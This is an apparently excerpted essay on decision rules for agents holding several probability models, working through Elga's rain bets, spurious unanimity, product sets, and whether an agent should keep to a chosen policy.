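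Elga argued that every good rule for an agent with a set of probabilities permits refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), several philosophers pointed out a rule that forbids it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this rule has odd consequences in other decisions, and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets.

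An agent with eight policies can find the undominated ones by hand. For a longer list of options, Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a single run of a standard optimization method can check whether a mixture of the others dominates a given option. But larger decision trees have far too many policies to list.

### Why the agent must be able to draw lots

The theorem fails if the agent cannot randomize. Suppose it has enough cash for only one of Elga's bets. A has a negative expected value under the 0.8 model, and B has one under the 0.1 model, so neither bet beats refusing both under both models. But refusing both doesn't maximize any weighted average of the two models' expected values, because for every weighting at least one of the bets has a positive average. The theorem holds again if the agent can toss a coin to choose between A and B, because the toss is worth $2.50 under both models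 and so dominates refusing both.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three decision rules on a similar case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. One option pays 1 in the first of two states, another pays 1 in the second, and the third pays 0.4 in either. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that picks the option with the highest minimum expected value takes the sure 0.4. An agent that requires an option to be best under at least one model rejects only the sure 0.4, since under every model one of the other options has an expected value of at least 0.5. An agent that rejects an option only if another is better under every model may pick any of the three, as long as it can't toss a coin to choose between the first two.

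If the agent can randomize, a coin toss between the first two options is worth 0.5 under every model, which rules out the sure 0.4. The statistician Peter Walley proved that when the agent can randomize and its set of models is convex and closed (meaning it includes its own boundary), an option is undominated exactly when it is best under some model. Schervish and colleagues show that closure matters with an example where adding or removing a single boundary point determines whether an undominated option is best under any model.

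Critch and Russell assume that the agent draws a policy by lottery once, at the start, and then follows it throughout. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B may therefore end up committed to A alone, which the 0.8 model would have vetoed.

### How evidence shifts the weights

The theorem also covers policies that respond to new information. Critch and Russell suggest imagining that someone tosses a weighted coin at the start to decide which model is true. A policy is undominated if, for some weighting of the coin, it is the best policy for an agent that doesn't know the result. The weights work like prior probabilities for the models.

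They also change like prior probabilities. After some observations, the best action is the one that maximizes the sum, over all the models, of

w_i × P_i(observations so far) × E_i(final payoff, given those observations).

P_i is the probability that model i gave to the observations, given what the agent did, and E_i is the expected value under that model after updating. The better a model predicted the observations, the more influence it has over later choices.

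Suppose a weather forecast arrives before Elga's two offers, and in both models forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. The 0.1 model gives a 26% chance of a rain forecast (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the 0.8 model gives 68%. If the models start with equal weights, a rain forecast changes the weights to a ratio of 26 to 68, which leaves the 0.1 model with about 28% of the weight. The averaged chance of rain rises from 45% to about 77%, so the agent should take B and decline A. After a dry forecast, it should take A and decline B.

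This policy wins $15 when the forecast is right and loses $10 when it is wrong, so under every model it is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = $10, twice as much as taking both bets. Yet the models still disagree about each bet after the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, B is worth about $13.50 under the 0.8 model but −$2.30 under the 0.1 model. An agent that required agreement on each bet separately would still refuse both.

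Critch and Russell give an example in which keeping the weights fixed leaves both people expecting less. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If a robot gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that always gave their interests equal weight would split the cake whatever its color, since 20 + 20 is more than 30, and each would expect only 20. No other fixed weights give both of them 27.

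Alice and Bob want different things, but an agent's models share a goal, so shifting the weights is the same as averaging the models into one probability distribution and updating it by Bayes' rule.

### Advice that depends on research

The forecast example resembles a debate about the long-run effects of people's actions. Some philosophers think these effects are so uncertain that, for almost any action, reasonable models disagree about whether it does more good than harm. Clifton and DiGiovanni are sympathetic to this view in *Winning isn't enough* (2024). In a comment on the essay, Lukas asked whether the view also holds for plans, since there are so many more plans than actions.

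In his example, a friend is about to donate $1,000 to AI alignment research and asks for advice. If the adviser says the cause is good, the friend will give $2,000. If the adviser says it is bad, the friend will give nothing. The adviser has no idea whether such donations help or harm in the long run, but could investigate first. The investigation has a 50% chance of making the cause look very slightly better and a 50% chance of making it look very slightly worse.

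To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that giving $1,000 to the cause does 100 units of good under an optimistic model and 100 units of harm under a pessimistic one. Good news from the research raises the value of the gift by 1 unit under either model, and bad news lowers it by 1.

| Plan | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | −100 | 100 |
| Always recommend the cause | −200 | 200 |
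| Always advise against it | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend it after good news, advise against it after bad | −99 | 101 |

The models disagree about whether either fixed piece of advice is better than silence, and they still disagree after the research, because it moves each estimate by only one unit, which is too little to change its sign. But the conditional plan is one unit better than silence under both models. The friend still gives $1,000 on average, but the money goes to the cause only when the news is good.

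The plan depends on the models agreeing about the chance of good news. Someone pointed out in reply to Lukas that if the chance were 60% under every model, the amounts could be changed to keep the expected donation at $1,000. If the models disagree about the chance, no amounts will do this under every model. Suppose the chance were 60% under the pessimistic model and still 50% under the optimistic one. With the original amounts, the expected donation under the pessimistic model would be $1,200, which makes the plan about 19 units worse than silence. Lukas thought the argument works only for someone who knows which considerations count for the cause and which count against it but can't weigh them up.

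One of the essay's authors objected that research has side effects. Doing the research and acting on it may be better than doing the research and saying nothing, but research also takes time that could have gone to something else, and the effects of that are uncertain too. The plan may therefore be incomparable to doing no research. Information that arrives without effort avoids this problem, but a larger donation has many effects besides advancing the cause, and the information would have to be good news about all these effects taken together. Lukas accepted that side effects could change the result.

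Another commenter later assumed away the side effects. In this version, the research is a five-second lookup of a new report, and any effects of spending those seconds cancel out. The conditional plan then beats doing nothing. The commenter thought this contradicted the claim that the adviser can't compare the options. The author pointed out that recommending the cause without research can still be incomparable to advising against it, and the commenter agreed. So the example shows that a plan can pass a vote that each of its steps would fail, but the side effects leave it unclear how often real plans will pass.

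Lukas also worried about agents that require only an undominated plan and then choose by some other standard. Suppose that standard ranks silence first, a fixed recommendation second and the conditional plan last. The agent rules out silence because the conditional plan beats it, and then chooses the fixed recommendation, which is incomparable to silence and ranks below it on the agent's own standard. The author replied that they had assumed the other standard would favor only undominated plans, and that it wasn't obvious what to do otherwise. An agent that also requires its plan to beat the default avoids this result. If the default is silence, the fixed recommendation fails because it is worse than silence under the pessimistic model, and the conditional plan passes.

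### Does the agent believe the average?

The agent refused to average its models because it had no good weights for them, yet it now acts as if it had averaged them. It may seem to have ended up with the probabilities it set out to avoid.

According to Clifton and DiGiovanni, arguments about sure losses show that an agent's behavior should fit some probability distribution, but not that the agent must write that distribution down or use it to decide. The distribution that fits its choices "might have nothing to do with the beliefs you consciously endorse". An agent could use Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality to find the permissible plans, then choose among them by their lowest expected value or by a moral rule. In Elga's case, an agent can take both bets because together they pay a sure $5, without any view about rain. That choice fits every weight from 2/7 to 4/7, so it doesn't reveal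 a single average that the agent might believe.

Lukas proposed a stricter test, under which the distribution that fits an agent's behavior must also seem reasonable to the agent. He doubted that many people's lives would pass. Someone who works on animal welfare might change their plans a great deal after learning how shrimp are slaughtered, but not at all after learning something important about the long-run future. Only strange beliefs would make that whole pattern the best way to improve total welfare. The author rejected the test, arguing that the distribution is only a mathematical device for describing behavior.

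Lukas then tried to derive the test from betting. An agent should assign some probability to being asked to bet on almost any question. To have an undominated policy, it must set its odds in advance, and those odds must match the distribution that fits its behavior. He argued that this distribution must be in the agent's set of models, since the agent may bet only at odds within that set.

The author replied that this follows only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose the reasonable probabilities for some claim run from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7. The agent may bet at 0.5, because some models favor one side of the bet and some favor the other, but 0.5 is not one of the reasonable probabilities. Adding it to make the set convex wouldn't make it reasonable.

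The donation example has the same structure. The conditional plan has the highest weighted average only when the averaged value of a $1,000 donation is between −1 and 1. This requires a weight of 49.5% to 50.5% on the pessimistic model. Under both models, the value is far from zero. An adviser could find both models reasonable and still think it absurd to believe that the donation makes almost no difference.

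Philosophers disagree about whether sets of models should be convex. Isaac Levi thought they should, because an agent undecided between two distributions ought to keep every possible compromise open, and weighted averages look like compromises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* comments that Levi never made it very clear why compromises should be weighted averages.

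Averaging can also remove a property that the models agree on. In an example from the encyclopedia's main article, two models both treat two events as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The equal average gives each event a probability of 1/2, so the chance of both would be 1/4 if they were independent. But the average chance of both is 5/18, which is slightly higher. An agent that believed the average would therefore treat one event as evidence for the other, even though the events are independent in both models. A defender of averaging could answer that the first event is evidence about which model is right, but that answer makes sense only if the agent is willing to give the models probabilities.

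Whether the set is convex doesn't affect the vote, but it does affect Lukas's test. If the set contains only the 0.1 and 0.8 models, taking A alone is best under one and taking B alone is best under the other. Taking both is best under neither, so an agent that had to act on a belief from its set would give up the sure $5.

Lukas's betting argument is partly right, because with enough possible offers an undominated policy does need exact prices. Suppose the agent will have one chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. An undominated policy has to set a cut-off c and buy whenever the price is lower, since paying a high price while refusing a low one is wasteful. If the chance of rain is p, the policy is worth pc − c²/2, which is highest when c equals p. The agent therefore acts exactly like someone who thinks the chance of rain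 is c. Any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.8 is undominated.

But changing the default changes which of these cut-offs also beat it. If the default is never to buy, then by the 0.1 model's estimate only cut-offs below 0.2 do better, and the agent acts as if rain were unlikely. If the default is a standing order to buy at any price, then by the 0.8 model's estimate only cut-offs above 0.6 do better, and the agent acts as if rain were likely. The models and the evidence are the same in both cases. A belief about rain shouldn't depend on the agent's default, so it is hard to read these weights as the agent's beliefs, even though its prices are exact. This leaves open whether an agent that keeps to such prices still has incomplete preferences.

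## Policies that pass because the models disagree

Elga's two bets pass together because they pay $5 whether or not it rains. But a vote on policies only compares expected values, so it can also pass a policy that has a positive expected value under every model but doesn't guarantee a gain. Such a policy may pass only because the models' errors, if they are errors, happen to offset each other.

### Two bets on separate events

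This time, let H be a win for one football team and K a win for another team, in a different match. The agent can make an even bet of $10 on each, winning $10 if the team wins and losing $10 otherwise. If the team's chance of winning is p, the bet is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

The agent has two models, and both treat the matches as independent. Model 1 gives H a chance of 0.9 and K a chance of 0.4, while model 2 gives H 0.4 and K 0.9. Each bet is therefore worth $8 under one model and −$2 under the other. The agent refuses both bets under step-level unanimity but takes both under policy-level unanimity, because together they are worth $6 under each model.

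If the chance of winning each bet is really 0.4, the package is worth −$4, and the chance of losing both bets, and so $20, is 36%. Both models estimate that chance at 6%.

Elga's bets can't produce such a surprise, even if no model in the set gives the true chance of rain. If the chances of H and K are p and q, the new package is worth 20(p + q) − 20, which is positive only when p + q is more than 1. The sum is 1.3 under both models, and they don't need to agree on anything else for the package to pass.

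How far the agent should trust that agreement depends on why the models disagree about everything else. Suppose a star player has joined one of the two teams, and the agent doesn't know which. A team with the star wins 90% of the time, and a team without him wins 40% of the time. The two models cover all the possibilities, so taking both bets is sensible. Suppose instead that the models come from two tipsters, each with a different favorite team. Both tipsters could be too optimistic about their favorites, in which case each team would have only a 40% chance of winning. The models' numbers are the same in both cases, so the vote gives the same result.

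### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists have studied a related problem called spurious unanimity, a term from the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, criticizes the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if all its members do.

In Mongin's example, a poor country could get a bridge to a richer neighbor at no cost to itself. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that it ends a way of life they consider backward. The other group treasures that way of life, but they expect the neighbor's businesses to take no interest in such a small country, so the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that their agreement supports neither building it nor leaving it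 unbuilt, because whoever decides for the country needs reasons rather than bare preferences, and the citizens' reasons conflict.

The citizens disagree about both what will happen and what would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out. The agent's models share a goal, so they can't disagree about what would be good. In the football example, a disagreement about H cancels a disagreement about K.

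*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a closer case. Several experts all value an option at 100, but their beliefs differ so much that the decision maker doubts the consensus and chooses something safe. This makes sense for someone who suspects that the right view is more pessimistic than any expert's. In the football example, that view is a 0.4 chance for each team, which neither tipster believes. The paper finds it more plausible to follow a unanimous panel when the decision maker has enough confidence in the panel as a whole.

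### What the proposed restrictions would block

Mongin considers a narrower principle, under which a shared preference counts only if people also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. Whether this principle blocks the football package depends on how the package is described. The models disagree about which team is more likely to win, so the principle blocks the package if the reasons for it include each team's chances. But the package can also be described as a bet on how many of the two teams win. Both models give a 36% chance of two wins, 58% of one and 6% of none, so under this description they agree about everything and the principle allows the package. Mongin acknowledges that whether a case counts as spurious depends on how one specifies people's reasons. Elga's pair is less ambiguous because its payoff doesn't depend on the weather, so the chance of rain isn't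 a reason for it.

Mongin also rejects the narrower principle, because people can agree on a probability and still mislead an observer. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, since the total is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

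Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this kind of failure "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. It arises when people have different private information, and Mongin shows that in his example it disappears once the two people hear each other's answers. It can affect an agent that polls separate systems, each with its own data, but not one whose models all use the same evidence.

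Complementary ignorance also undermines a restriction that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004, which applies the Pareto principle to an option only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events that determine its outcomes. The football package meets this condition because the models agree on the chances of two wins, one win and none, so it still passes.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that a geometric average of people's beliefs gives the right answer in one example of complementary ignorance. A geometric average multiplies probabilities where an ordinary one adds them, so it rules out anything that even one person has ruled out. The geometric average does not help with the football bets, where it gives each team about a 71% chance and makes the package worth more than $8.

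Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a different condition. Everyone must prefer the change, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill have a dollar each and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, so both expect to gain. The bet fails the test because no single probability would make it attractive to both. In another example, an investor puts $1 million into a start-up in return for half the profit. The founder thinks the chance of success is 90% and the investor thinks it is 30%, but the deal passes because both would want it if they both put the chance at 90%.

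This condition blocks nothing when the voters are models that share a goal. If every model approves of a package, then any one of them supplies the single belief that the test asks for. The test is designed for bets between people, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can't be right. The football package does well if either model is right, and the danger is that neither is. (The condition may also be too narrow for people who don't act on exact probabilities, according to Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*.)

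*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each person have a set of models. Suppose the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If the European Commission has to respect every preference that both governments hold under all their models, it may use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%. This gives no guidance when the ranges don't overlap, so the paper also considers a weaker principle that covers only choices where people want the same outcomes. The Commission may then use any weighted average of the models that somebody finds plausible, which here allows any probability from 10% to 60%.

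An agent's models all assign the same values to outcomes, so the weaker principle applies to them. It requires the agent to approve the football package, because the chances of H and K still add up to 1.3 in any weighted average of the two models. A model that gives both teams 0.4 is not an average of the two, so the principle doesn't allow the agent to count it when deciding.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider the principle that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either. They show that this too can produce spurious agreement, even among people with the same set of models. In their example, Ann and Bob both put the chance of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. If the event happens, a reform gains Ann 30 units of utility and loses Bob 70. If it doesn't, Ann loses 70 and Bob gains 30. Neither judges the status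 quo at least as good as the reform, because each does better with the reform under some of the models, so the principle forbids society to make that judgment. But Ann is relying on models near 0.8 and Bob on models near 0.2, and the reform lowers their average utility by 20 whether or not the event happens.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore also limit their principle to cases where people want the same outcomes. For any selection of one model from each person, the principle requires society's set to contain at least one weighted average of those models. In the football example, the agent's set must include at least one average of models 1 and 2, but it can also include other models, such as the one that gives both teams 0.4. If the agent adds that model, the package becomes incomparable to refusing both bets, and an agent with inertia refuses.

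The package passes all these restrictions, except under one reading of Mongin's principle. To block it, the agent needs a model that isn't an average of those it has. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give a reason to consider such models, which is that when people's beliefs conflict, some must be wrong and all might be. They use this point to allow more trades, since the single belief in their test can be any belief. For an agent that requires its models to agree unanimously, the same point is a reason to add more models.

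### Mixing and matching the models

One way to add models to the vote is to create one for every combination of the existing models' estimates for each event. A set that already contains all these combinations is called a product set. For the football bets, the product set has four models.

| Chance of H | Chance of K | Bet on H | Bet on K | Both bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
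| 0.4 | 0.9 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The third model rules out the package. In imprecise probability, *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) also takes the worst case over all products of the separate models, and calls the result the strong product.

With a product set, the agent loses no guaranteed gain by voting on each offer separately, as long as the offers have separate payoffs. Here the guaranteed gain of a policy is its lowest expected gain over the default across the models. Payoffs are separate when each offer depends on its own event and pays the same whatever else the agent holds. Suppose there are n such offers, with payoffs X_1, …, X_n, and let m_i be the lowest expected value of X_i under any model in the set C. Then the guaranteed gain from taking all n offers is

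m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n.

The proof has two halves.

1. The package can't do worse than this sum. Under any model p in C, the expected value of the package is E_p[X_1] + … + E_p[X_n], because expected values add up. Each term is at least m_i, so the total is at least the sum of the m_i.
2. Some model makes the package do exactly this badly. For each offer, choose a model under which its expected value is m_i. These may be n different models, but C is a product set, so it also contains a model that agrees with the first about the first event, with the second about the second event, and so on. Under that model, the package is worth exactly the sum of the m_i. (If no model reaches the lowest value exactly, the same argument gets as close to it as one likes.)

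The formula applies to any selection from the offers, so the selection with the largest guaranteed gain consists of the offers for which m_i is above zero. Those are exactly the offers that an agent accepts under step-level unanimity. Adding an offer with a negative m_i lowers the guaranteed gain, and accepting it with, say, a 30% probability lowers the gain by 30% of that amount. A package that contains such an offer may still beat the default if the other offers make up for the loss.

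*Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2018) proves a more general version of the formula, called external additivity, that also covers events with infinitely many possible outcomes. The formula makes separate offers easy to handle, but some planning problems stay hard even for sets much like product sets.

The result requires both conditions, and it assumes that the agent learns nothing between offers that is relevant to a later one. The original two football models fail one condition because neither combines the two low chances. The worst cases add up to −$4, but the package is worth $6 under both models. Elga's bets fail the other condition because both depend on rain. Their worst cases, −$5 and −$7.50, add up to −$12.50, but no model can produce that total, since the model would have to give rain a chance of 0.8 for one bet and 0.1 for the other. The pair is worth $5 under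 every model, however much the agent enlarges its set. A vote on policies with a product set therefore rejects the football package but keeps the sure gain from Elga's bets.

### What the larger set costs

Each added model is another possible veto, and some vetoes will be mistaken. In the star player example, one of the teams must have him, so a model that gives both teams 0.4 describes an impossible situation. An agent that gives this model a vote needlessly turns down an expected $6.

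The cost grows with the number of bets. Suppose there are ten matches and ten models. Each model gives a different team a 0.4 chance of winning and the other nine teams a 0.9 chance. Betting on all ten teams is worth 9 × 8 − 2 = $70 under every model. But the product set has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, and under one of them all ten teams have a 0.4 chance, so the package is worth −$20. The agent therefore refuses the package, as it refuses each bet separately.

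A smaller enlargement may be enough. If k of the ten teams are weak, the package is worth 80 − 10k dollars, so it is worth taking with up to seven weak teams. An agent that allowed for up to three weak teams would accept all ten bets and expect at least $50. If it allowed for two weak teams in the original example, it would refuse the package. But someone has to decide how many weak teams to allow for, and nothing in the models helps with that choice.

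The method in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* has a similar drawback but a different purpose. It enlarges a panel of experts so that the panel doesn't regret its decisions after learning something partway through. The enlarged panel, called the rectangular hull, combines any expert's view of what they will learn with any expert's view of what would follow from it. If the football panel learns the result of the first match before the second, the enlarged panel also includes a model that gives both teams 0.4. The original experts keep their vetoes, so the larger panel can rank fewer pairs of options. Relying on a single expert would avoid both the regret and the refusals, but according to the paper, there is no objective way to choose the best one.

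A rectangular hull also depends on the order in which information arrives, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out. The agent may therefore need a different set of models if the second match finishes first.

### A limit on each step

The models can approve a policy even if some of its steps look very bad under one of them. Suppose a policy has two steps, with these expected values.

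| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | −100 | 101 |
| Second step | 101 | −100 |
| Both steps | 1 | 1 |

The policy passes the vote because its expected gain is $1 under each model. If the payoffs are separate, the product set contains a model under which the policy is worth −$200. If the agent takes the first step and something prevents the second, it is left with something worth −$100 under model 1.

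A hybrid rule could prevent this by letting the agent adopt a policy only if it passes the vote and no model expects any single step to lose more than some amount L. With L set at $10, the agent rejects the policy in the table and gives up only $1 of expected gain. The rule doesn't require the agent to add models.

But the limit is a poor test of whether the models' agreement is spurious. In the football package, no step has an expected loss of more than $2 under either model. In Elga's pair, taking B after A lowers the expected value by $7.50 under the 0.1 model. Any limit loose enough to allow Elga's bets therefore allows the football bets too. A limit of $5 would block Elga's bets, which together guarantee a $5 gain, and allow the football package, which could be worth −$4.

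The limit does control the size of the loss. If a policy has n steps with separate payoffs, each step's worst case is at least −L, so by the sum formula the policy's expected loss is at most nL under every model in the product set. With two steps and a limit of $2, the bound is $4, which is exactly what the football package loses if both teams are weak.

This bound grows with the number of steps, so someone could get around the limit by dividing a large step into small ones. A step with an expected loss of $100 under some model would fail a $10 limit, but fifty steps with an expected loss of $2 each would pass. Limiting the total of the worst cases over the whole policy prevents this, though on its own it would still count Elga's pair as a possible loss of $12.50.

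A better version would first group the steps that depend on the same event, then apply the limit to each group's worst case as well as to the total. Elga's two bets form one group, whose worst case is a gain of $5, so they pass even with a limit of zero. The football bets form two groups, each with a worst case of −$2, so they fail unless the agent is willing to risk an expected loss of $4 in total. The agent would need to know which payoffs depend on the same events, which is easy for bets on the weather and football but may be hard for decisions with many side effects. Grouping also relies on the agent completing every step in a group, since bet A alone would fail a limit of zero.

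## Keeping to a policy once it is chosen

A policy that wins a vote at the start can be voted down partway through. Suppose the agent has adopted the policy of taking both of Elga's bets and has accepted bet A. When it is offered bet B, it has two options.

| From here the agent can | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take B as planned | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse B and hold A alone | 12.5 | −5 |

Under the 0.1 model, taking both bets is better than taking neither, but taking only A is better still. If the agent takes A and then holds a new vote on whether to add B, the 0.1 model vetoes B. The agent is left with A alone, which is worth $5 less than doing nothing under the 0.8 model, where A was acceptable only because B was to follow.

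The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, where each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. An outside constraint would solve the problem. If the agent had signed a contract with a penalty of more than $7.50 for refusing B, taking B would be the better choice even under the 0.1 model. Without a constraint, the agent needs its own reason to keep to the policy, and Elga argues that it has none.

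### Elga's case against plans and sequences

Elga considers a proposal that the philosopher Tom Dougherty described without endorsing. Under this proposal, whenever an agent acts, it also plans its later actions, and it follows that plan unless something unforeseen happens. So an agent that refuses A also plans to accept B. This seems to give defenders of imprecise probabilities what they need, because it forbids refusing both bets but still lets an agent that is only ever offered B accept or refuse it.

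Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation she refuses A and is then offered B, and in the other she is offered only B. The proposal requires her to accept B only in the first. Yet her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting B and of refusing it. Since nothing Sally cares about differs, Elga concludes that rationality can't require different things of her.

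A defender might say that Sally has a plan in one situation and not in the other, and that it is irrational to break a plan without good reason. Elga replies that if breaking a plan makes Sally feel guilty, she cares about something besides money, which the example rules out. If she doesn't mind, he finds it hard to see why breaking a plan should count against an action, and he considers a bare rule against it implausible.

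He gives the same answer to a proposal adapted from Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, which applies to sequences of actions as well as single ones. It permits refusing A or refusing B, but not refusing one after the other. This proposal also treats Sally's two situations differently. Refusing B is a permissible action in both, but a perfectly rational agent would also have to avoid irrational sequences, and refusing B completes such a sequence only if Sally has already refused A.

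Elga's comparison also applies to an agent that has accepted A as half of a plan. Suppose a second agent has the same models but received A as a gift. If someone now offers B to both agents, they face the same choice, shown in the table above. The agent with the plan is supposed to take B. The other agent never adopted a plan, so its default is to hold A alone, and the 0.1 model vetoes B. If Sally must make the same choice in both of her situations, these two agents must also make the same choice.

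### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier reject Elga's conclusion about plans. On their view, known as resolute choice, a rational agent must sometimes follow its plan even when doing so doesn't particularly serve its desires at the time. They appeal to circumstances in which people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes the agent as picking its favorite plan on the assumption that it will carry the plan out, and then carrying it out even if this means acting against its preferences later. People in AI alignment often discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

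Elga is convinced by Michael Bratman's objection that the general usefulness of keeping plans seems a poor reason to keep one when doing so does harm. Bratman adapted the objection from J. J. C. Smart's complaint that some utilitarians worship rules, following a rule meant to do good even when breaking it would do more good. McClennen and Laura DeHelian wrote a reply.

The objection is hardest to answer for an agent with a single model. If leaving the plan is better according to that model, the agent has to act against its own judgment to stay. The agent holding bet A has no such preference to act against, because refusing B is better according to one of its models and worse according to another. It needs only a way to settle choices on which its models disagree, which is a weaker requirement than resoluteness.

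### Looking ahead from the worst case

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, questions whether Elga has a case against every rule for agents with several models. Elga values each bet as if it were the only one, but an agent that knows B is coming should, when deciding on A, also consider what it will do about B. Saying that taking both bets beats taking neither doesn't help Elga, because the agent never chooses directly between those two options. It first chooses whether to take A and then whether to take B. Chandler grants that being able to bind oneself to a series of actions is convenient, but says rationality can't require an agent to have that option.

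Chandler then proves that an agent will take at least one of the bets if it ranks options by their lowest expected value and looks ahead. The agent must know its own models and be certain that it will choose rationally at the second offer, keep the same view of rain, and remember what it did. With Elga's range of 0.1 to 0.8, the argument goes as follows.

1. If the agent has taken A, stopping there has a lowest value of −$5 and adding B has a lowest value of $5. It will take B.
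2. If it has refused A, taking B has a lowest value of −$7.50 and doing nothing is worth $0. It will refuse B.
3. So accepting A leads to $5 and refusing A leads to nothing. It accepts A.

The agent gets the $5 without needing to keep to any plan. Foresight didn't help when the models had to agree on each step, but under the worst-case ranking A alone has a low value, which gives the agent a reason to add B.

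Rules that only forbid dominated options don't guarantee this. Suppose an agent rejects an option only if another is better under every model, and it expects a 50% chance of taking B whether or not it accepts A. Under the 0.8 model, accepting A is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = $0, and refusing it is worth 0.5 × 10 = $5. The agent may therefore refuse A and then refuse B as well.

Chandler mentions Teddy Seidenfeld's criticism that the worst-case ranking can give free information a negative value. For example, the two football bets are worth $6 together under both models, so an agent that is offered both before either match will take both. But suppose it learns the result of the first match before it is offered the second bet. The first bet is then settled, and the second has a lowest value of −$2, so the agent will refuse it. The agent can foresee this, and the first bet on its own also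 has a lowest value of −$2, so it refuses that too and ends up with nothing. By its own ranking, it would have done better without learning the result.

### Acting on one of the models

The philosopher Sarah Moss compares an agent that has imprecise probabilities with a person in a moral dilemma. The agent can identify with one precise probability and act on it, although its imprecise beliefs don't require that particular one. Doing so doesn't change the agent's opinion about rain, unlike the proposal on which acting narrows the range of probabilities.

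An agent that identifies with a probability of 0.5 takes both of Elga's bets. One that identifies with 0.1 takes only A, and one that identifies with 0.8 takes only B. None of them refuses both. But an agent that identified with 0.8 when offered A and switched to 0.1 when offered B, without any new evidence, would refuse both. So the agent still needs to be steady over time, but now about which probability it identifies with.

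This approach also gives up unanimity, since the 0.8 model would veto taking A alone.

### Making the plan the new default

Under step-level unanimity, each time the agent accepts an offer, what it then holds becomes its new default. The agent can treat a policy the same way. Once a policy wins the vote, carrying it out becomes the default, and the agent abandons it only if every model favors doing so. For Elga's bets, the agent could depart from its plan in the following ways.

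| Course of action | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 | Which model blocks it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take both as planned | 5 | 5 | |
| Refuse A, then take B | −7.5 | 10 | 0.1 model |
| Take A, then refuse B | 12.5 | −5 | 0.8 model |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | both models |

At the first offer, skipping A and waiting for B is better under the 0.8 model, but the 0.1 model rules it out. At the second offer, stopping at A is better under the 0.1 model, but the 0.8 model rules it out because refusing B would cost $10. The agent therefore takes both bets. It needs no penalty for breaking its plan, and it never takes an action that all its models rule out.

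The agent can still leave its plan for a better option. Suppose that after accepting A, it can exchange its ticket and the coming offer of B for a sure $6. This is better than the plan's $5 under every model, so the agent makes the exchange, but it would turn down a sure $4.

The additive proof for step-level unanimity also works when the plan replaces the original holding. Under every model, the later changes leave the agent at least as well off in expectation as the plan would have. The plan was already better in expectation than the original default under every model, so the whole run is too. This requires the agent to have the right list of upcoming offers when it values the plan.

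Elga would presumably say that this only repeats the rule against breaking plans. In his comparison, the agent with the plan takes B and the agent with the gift refuses it, although they hold the same ticket and have the same beliefs. But an agent with inertia already makes choices like these. In the endowment effect, for example, the agent refuses bet A if it holds nothing but keeps bet A if it already has it. So Elga's comparison counts against keeping any default, and an agent that accepts inertia has no special reason to give up plans.

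An agent's designer can also agree with Elga that rationality doesn't require Sally to accept B. When the models disagree, neither choice is irrational, but the agent still has to choose. Following its earlier plan is at least as reasonable as tossing a coin, and it secures the $5. To an observer, this can look like the sunk cost effect, in which people continue something because of what they have already put into it. *Choices without preferences* includes this effect among the apparent anomalies that its analysis of rational choice with incomplete preferences helps explain.

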